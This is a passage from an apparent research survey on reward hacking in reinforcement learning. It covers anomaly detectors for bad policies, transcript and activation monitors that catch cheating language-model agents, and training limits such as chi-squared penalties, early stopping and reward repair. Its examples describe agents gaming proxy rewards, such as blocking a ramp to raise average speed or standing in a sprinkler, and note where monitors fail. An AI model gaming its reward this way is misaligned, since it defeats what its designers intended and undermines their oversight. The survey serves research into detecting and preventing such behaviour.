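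Noise also makes a fall hard to detect. If each true reward is 0 or 1 and the average is 0.6, a test on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. The difference between two independent tests has a standard error of about 0.07, so a measured fall of 0.05 could easily be chance. Testing on the same prompts each time reduces the noise, but the developer still has to measure true reward. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n requires a sample of true rewards, for example from a judge too expensive to use all the time. Mahmoud and colleagues' stopping signal does not need true rewards, but it tracks progress towards a rubric, which may be flawed.

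### Polynomaly: detecting a bad policy directly

If trends don't reliably give a warning, a developer might inspect each new agent before using it. Pan and colleagues proposed a task called Polynomaly to test how well this can be done. A detector receives a trusted policy, which is a smaller network that behaves acceptably, and an unknown policy. It scores how anomalous the unknown policy's behaviour is without seeing the true reward. The scores are then checked against labels from one of the researchers, who classed each policy as acceptable or problematic.

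Pan and colleagues' detectors compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two policies' probabilities and then takes the mean KL divergence of each policy from that average. Another is the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(a) × q(a)))

where the sum is over all actions a. Suppose that on a given day in the COVID simulation, the trusted policy raises restrictions with probability 0.1, lowers them with probability 0.1 and keeps them with probability 0.8. The unknown policy's probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then about 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is about 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1.

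Pan and colleagues judge the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problematic policy than to a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. For example, if the problematic policies score 0.9 and 0.4 and the acceptable ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the detector ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 75%.

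The detectors performed poorly and inconsistently. On the COVID policies, one had an AUROC of 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing, and another had 88.1%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one case. A developer could not have relied on any of them without knowing beforehand which one suited the problem.

The samples were also small. The two COVID figures are consistent with a test of 13 policies, six of one kind and seven of the other, in which 19 and 37 of the 42 pairs were ranked correctly. With so few policies, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom can change the AUROC by 14 to 17 percentage points. The 88.1% is therefore weak evidence of a good detector, although the gap between the two figures is probably too large to come from one misplaced policy.

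A more basic weakness of the approach is that different behaviour isn't necessarily worse. A larger Riverraid agent that steers better than the trusted one will choose different actions, so a detector that measures only distance will flag the improvement. The detector may also miss a single harmful action, like the driver's wrong exit, because the difference it makes is small when averaged over a long trip.

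### Later detectors

More recent detectors have scored better, but on other tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Polynomaly's. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander after introducing faults such as sensor noise or a stuck engine control. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.495 to 0.874, about as wide a spread as in 2022. But these detectors are designed to detect changes in the agent's surroundings or equipment, and there is no fault of that kind when an agent parks its cars on the ramp.

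Language-model agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because they leave a written record. METR (2025) had other language models read transcripts of agents at work, and the best monitor detected reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.96. Wu and Tang instead measured how strongly a model's internal activity resembled the activity produced by sentences about taking shortcuts. This measure separated cheating from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while unrelated measures, such as wordiness, scored 0.51 to 0.57. A traffic controller that outputs only accelerations leaves no transcript and has not learned the concept of a shortcut from human writing.

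Both methods detect cheating that is already happening. EleutherAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how likely a model is to cheat while cheating is still rare. It trains a copy of the model on examples of cheating. The copy writes the start of a line of reasoning, and the original model continues it. This produces cheating more often than ordinary sampling does, so the researchers correct for the difference when they estimate the natural rate. Early in training, however, their estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. If a model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, an estimate 100 times too low would be one in 100,000, and a developer might reasonably decide it was safe to continue.

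## What the finding implies for reward design and training limits

If developers can't reliably predict or detect a fall in true reward, they can still try to prevent it. They can limit training so that the agent never moves far from behaviour they trust, or repair the reward so that it stays accurate whatever the agent does. Limits look more important if capable agents will find the flaws in any practical reward, and repairs look more important if the quality of the reward matters much more than the agent's size. The two also work together, because a more accurate reward makes it safe to train further.

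### Why a good proxy fails in unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues judge reward hacking against a base policy. They argue that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a measure that tracks the true reward for that behaviour. They therefore require the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated (r > 0) over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

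A correlation calculated this way contains very little information about rare states. Suppose ordinary driving produces three situations:

| Situation | Share of time under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows freely | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic is congested | 49.5% | −1 | −1 |
| A stopped car blocks the ramp | 1% | 1.5 | −3 |

The proxy is wrong about blocked ramps, but its correlation with the true reward is still 0.90 because ordinary drivers block the ramp in only 1% of the data. An agent that maximises the proxy will block the ramp all the time if it can, and its true reward will be −3, compared with −0.03 for the base policy.

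### A guaranteed minimum

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward can't fall too far if the agent stays close enough to the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the occupancy measure has moved. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of

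(trained policy's occupancy)² / (base policy's occupancy)

minus 1. Suppose we record only whether the ramp is blocked. If the base policy blocks it 1% of the time and the trained policy 20%, χ² is about 3.6. If the trained policy blocks it 40% of the time, χ² rises to about 15.4, while the KL divergence rises only from 0.43 to 1.2. A χ² penalty is therefore much harsher on an agent that makes rare states common.

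Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − √(0.36 × 4)) / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have risen or fallen. The bound guarantees a gain only when χ² is below 6.25.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter minimum for the true gain. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward in standard units is 0.8 times the proxy plus 0.6 times a part the proxy doesn't track. When χ² is 4, the policy has moved a distance of √4 = 2. It has moved 1.5 in the direction that raises the proxy and, by Pythagoras, √(4 − 2.25) ≈ 1.32 in other directions. In the worst case, all of that other movement lowers the untracked part, so the true gain is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1.32 ≈ 0.41.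 When χ² is 9 and the movement toward the proxy is still 1.5, the same calculation gives −0.36.

Both formulas reach zero at the same χ², so the tighter one doesn't show that any additional policies are safe, but it gives a different training target. Liu and colleagues train the agent to maximise its worst-case true reward. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, as one would expect of a method designed for the worst case. They also found higher and steadier average reward across a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the method is useful.

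The formulas also show how much a better proxy helps. For a proxy gain of 1.5, an improvement in true reward is certain as long as χ² stays below these limits:

| Correlation under the base policy | Limit on χ² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 |
| 0.95 | 23.1 |

### Results in five settings

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method. The agent maximises

proxy return − λ√χ²

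where λ is the weight of the penalty. Nobody can calculate occupancy exactly in a large environment, so they train a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and estimate χ² from its output.

They tested the method on the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, on a language model, and on a small gridworld. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on rewards from a 70-million-parameter reward model, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the true reward. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it.

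The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The penalty rows use whichever type and weight of penalty worked best.

| Training | Traffic | COVID | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on changed actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.94 | 6.33 |
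| Proxy, penalty on changed occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | Same as for actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

With the best penalty, the true reward rose above the base policy's in every setting. In traffic and glucose, the penalised agents achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but in the COVID simulator they achieved only 21%.

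The language model improved slightly. In the median run, GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's answer better than the base model's in only 52.8% of comparisons.

### Why penalising changed actions can miss changed states

Penalising actions that differed from the base policy's barely helped in the COVID simulator and didn't help at all in the glucose simulator. The proxy there was the cost of treatment. Each dose was only slightly smaller than the base policy's, but the shortfalls added up to unhealthy blood sugar levels.

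A small change in action probabilities can greatly change where an agent spends its time. For example, a robot working on a landing might have a 1% chance at each step of going down a staircase it can't climb back up. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends about 50% of its discounted time on the landing. If training raises the chance to 2%, that share falls to 34%, even though the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities on the landing is only about 0.004.

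If the chances are 0.1% and 0.2% instead, and the discount factor is 0.999, the share still falls from 50% to about 33%, but the KL divergence is ten times smaller. The change in actions can be made as small as we like while the change in states stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost all penalties on changed actions fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

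The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer, because the answer is the model's only action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee compares the agent only with the base policy, so the base policy has to be decent. In the COVID simulator, the base policy earned far less than an agent trained on the true reward, and a penalty that keeps an agent close to a mediocre policy will probably limit how much it can improve. The base policy must also at least occasionally visit every state that the trained policy visits. If the agent can only do better by doing something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

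A designer also has to know the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards to choose the weight of the penalty. In theory, the weight should be √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. For a learned reward, held-out data can help estimate r. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 0.8 if the average squared error is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. For a hand-written reward, someone must measure the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour.

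In the experiments, the researchers tried many weights and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer who can't measure true reward would be unable to do. The choice matters, as the results for a χ² penalty on states and actions show:

| Weight (multiple of the proxy's standard deviation) | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −93.3 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −55.2 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −47.5 |
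| 0.5 | −1.38 | −50.9 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −113.3 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −72.6 |

In the traffic simulator, halving the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 removed nearly all the protection. Even at 0.1, the results varied so much that at least one of the five seeds must have performed very badly. Weights from 0.2 to 0.5 worked well in both simulators, and the theoretical weight for a correlation of 0.8 is 0.6, only slightly above that range.

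The glucose result at a weight of 1 shows that the theory's guarantee may not hold in practice. At that weight, an agent that perfectly optimised the penalised reward would do at least as well as the base policy, whatever the correlation. The actual agents did much worse, so either the training or the estimate of χ² must have failed.

### The geometry of early stopping

A simpler limit is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows how to work out when to stop if the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is.

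In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Return is the sum of occupancy times reward, so the return from each reward rises fastest in one fixed direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two rewards disagree. Training moves the agent roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy return.

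A room seen from above works the same way. Suppose the proxy rises fastest to the north, by 1 point per metre, and the true reward rises fastest 30° east of north, also by 1 point per metre. An agent walking north gains 1 point of proxy reward and 0.87 points of true reward per metre. Then it reaches a wall and has to follow it:

| Direction of the wall | Proxy gain per metre | True gain per metre |
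|---|---|---|
| 50° west of north | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 70° west of north | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| 70° east of north | 0.34 | 0.77 |

The agent should stop if the wall runs 70° west, because following it raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward can't fall if the angle between the rewards is at most θ and the proxy rises at no less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. Here sin 30° is 0.5, so the agent should continue along the wall at 50° and stop at either wall at 70°.

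Stopping at the wall that runs 70° east forgoes a large gain in true reward. The designer knows the size of the angle but not whether the true reward lies to the east or the west, so the stopping rule has to be based on the worse case.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated environments, with proxies at varying angles from the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other experiments there was no such fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward or make no difference. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

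The Goldilocks theorem shows that a little optimisation can help, and this geometry adds a way to tell when to stop. But the designer needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the real angle exceeds that limit, the stopping rule may give no protection in the worst case. In large environments, the designer would also have to estimate occupancy from sampled runs, which can take a lot of resources and give noisy estimates.

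### KL penalties

Engineers who train language models usually add a KL penalty rather than stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping early. In their runs with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an unpenalised run has a gold score of 1.0 when it passes a KL divergence of 10, and a penalised run settles at the same divergence. The penalised run will also have a gold score of about 1.0 but a higher proxy score, so the penalty makes the result look better without improving the gold score.

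Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did, but they don't know why.

Laidlaw and colleagues' results for the language model don't contradict this. The best KL penalty raised the median true reward from 16.37 to 16.81, but they compared it with an unpenalised run that had gone badly wrong, not with one stopped at its best point. Their results do suggest that the type of penalty matters. One of the five models trained with the KL penalty won only 11.9% of comparisons with the base model, while the worst model trained with the χ² penalty won 52.0%.

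### Filtering what the agent learns from

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out that keeping an agent near a safe policy can also block real improvement. They filter the agent's experience instead. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, their method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

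In one gridworld, diamonds are worth 1 point and rocks are worth -1, but flipping a switch raises the visible reward for rocks to 10. A copy of the agent that learned from the new reward would start collecting rocks. The agent's existing estimates still give rocks a negative value, so the method rejects the experience.

Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, agents with the filter earned about as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimates of return are always within ε of the truth, accepting a single piece of experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, though many small losses could still add up.

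The filter needs some initial experience free of hacking, which for the gridworlds meant building a safe version of each one. It is best suited to flaws that are absent from that experience, such as the switch. But an agent rewarded for average speed learns to value it from ordinary traffic. That agent might rate a blocked ramp as an improvement, and the filter would then let it through.

### Changing what the reward measures

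If the designer has used the wrong concept, the obvious fix is to replace it. In the simplified merging task, an agent trained on commute time instead of average speed would not be rewarded for stopping on the ramp, however capable it was.

The hard part is finding out which concept is wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a proxy reward, but its guarantee covers only two policies.

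Monitoring a larger area helps when the proxy reward covers too little, as in the traffic case where it covered only the road near the merge, but it doesn't fix a reward that measures the wrong quantity. In the merging task, the average speed already includes the stopped car, so monitoring more of the road would not have prevented the blocked ramp.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments (2026) are a more recent example of a reward that measures too little, since even a strong verifier couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. But the researchers didn't train a model on a wider rubric.

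### Refreshing preference data

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers the policy gave earlier, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Collecting new comparisons during training adds the unfamiliar answers to the reward model's data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this and found that the reward model's size still mattered.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when new data are worth collecting. In the room example, the agent reaches a wall that runs 70° west, where the proxy gains 0.34 points per metre. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards could be as large as 30°, the rule requires a gain of at least 0.5, so training must stop. If new data show that the angle is at most 15°, the threshold falls to sin 15° ≈ 0.26 and training can safely continue. The researchers explored this idea only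 briefly and left most of it to future work.

Fresh data may not remove every flaw, because of the mutual adaptation between model and evaluator that Wang and colleagues warn about.

### Using several rewards

A designer who isn't sure which reward is right can use several and distrust them where they disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does this with five separate estimates of each action's value and three simulated human annotators. The agent picks the action with the highest

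average value / (1 + λ × (α × spread of the estimates + β × spread of the annotators' ratings))

where λ, α and β set how much disagreement matters. Suppose all three are 1. An ordinary action has an average value of 6 and spreads of 0.2 and 0.1, so it scores 6 / 1.3 ≈ 4.6. A suspicious action has an average value of 9 and spreads of 0.5 and 1.0, so it scores 9 / 2.5 = 3.6, and the agent chooses the ordinary one. If every estimate and every annotator made the same mistake, both spreads would be zero and the agent would choose the suspicious action.

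In a 10-by-10 gridworld with three traps that gave misleading rewards, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. But the agent's average reward was only 1.23, even though reaching the goal was worth 10. Singha attributes the low reward to avoiding the traps. The low reward also suggests that the agent often failed to reach the goal. If so, it avoided the traps partly by doing very little.

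Liu and colleagues go further by considering every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In one version of their method, they narrow this set to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The designer can then see which weights would make the agent's behaviour look worst. This version offers no protection if the features omit something that matters, the same problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe for any incomplete proxy.

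### Whether the remedies hold up as agents grow

The most direct evidence across model sizes supports repairing the reward. When Yao and colleagues improved their reward for image questions, the hacking rate fell at all four model sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The new reward relied less on refusals and more on a reference answer. It therefore combined a better concept with a wider measure, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger verifier also reduced exploitation, but they tested it with only one policy size.

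There is less evidence on how training limits should change with agent size. Under the same penalties, Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model moved much further from its starting point than their largest, so a penalty weight that suits one size may be wrong for another. Laidlaw and colleagues used one network size in each setting, and Karwowski and colleagues increased the optimisation pressure in small environments without neural networks. Singha varied the size of the grid but not of the agent.

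In theory, a correctly weighted χ² penalty should work for agents of any size, because Laidlaw and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The penalised agent maximises, up to a constant factor, a guaranteed minimum on its gain in true reward, so a more capable agent ends up with a higher minimum.

This argument doesn't apply if the weight is too low. A designer might tune the penalty on a small agent that never finds the ramp-blocking policy, conclude that a weight of 0.05 is enough, and use the same weight on a larger agent that does find it. Repeating the traffic experiment with the same range of weights and several network sizes would show whether this happens.
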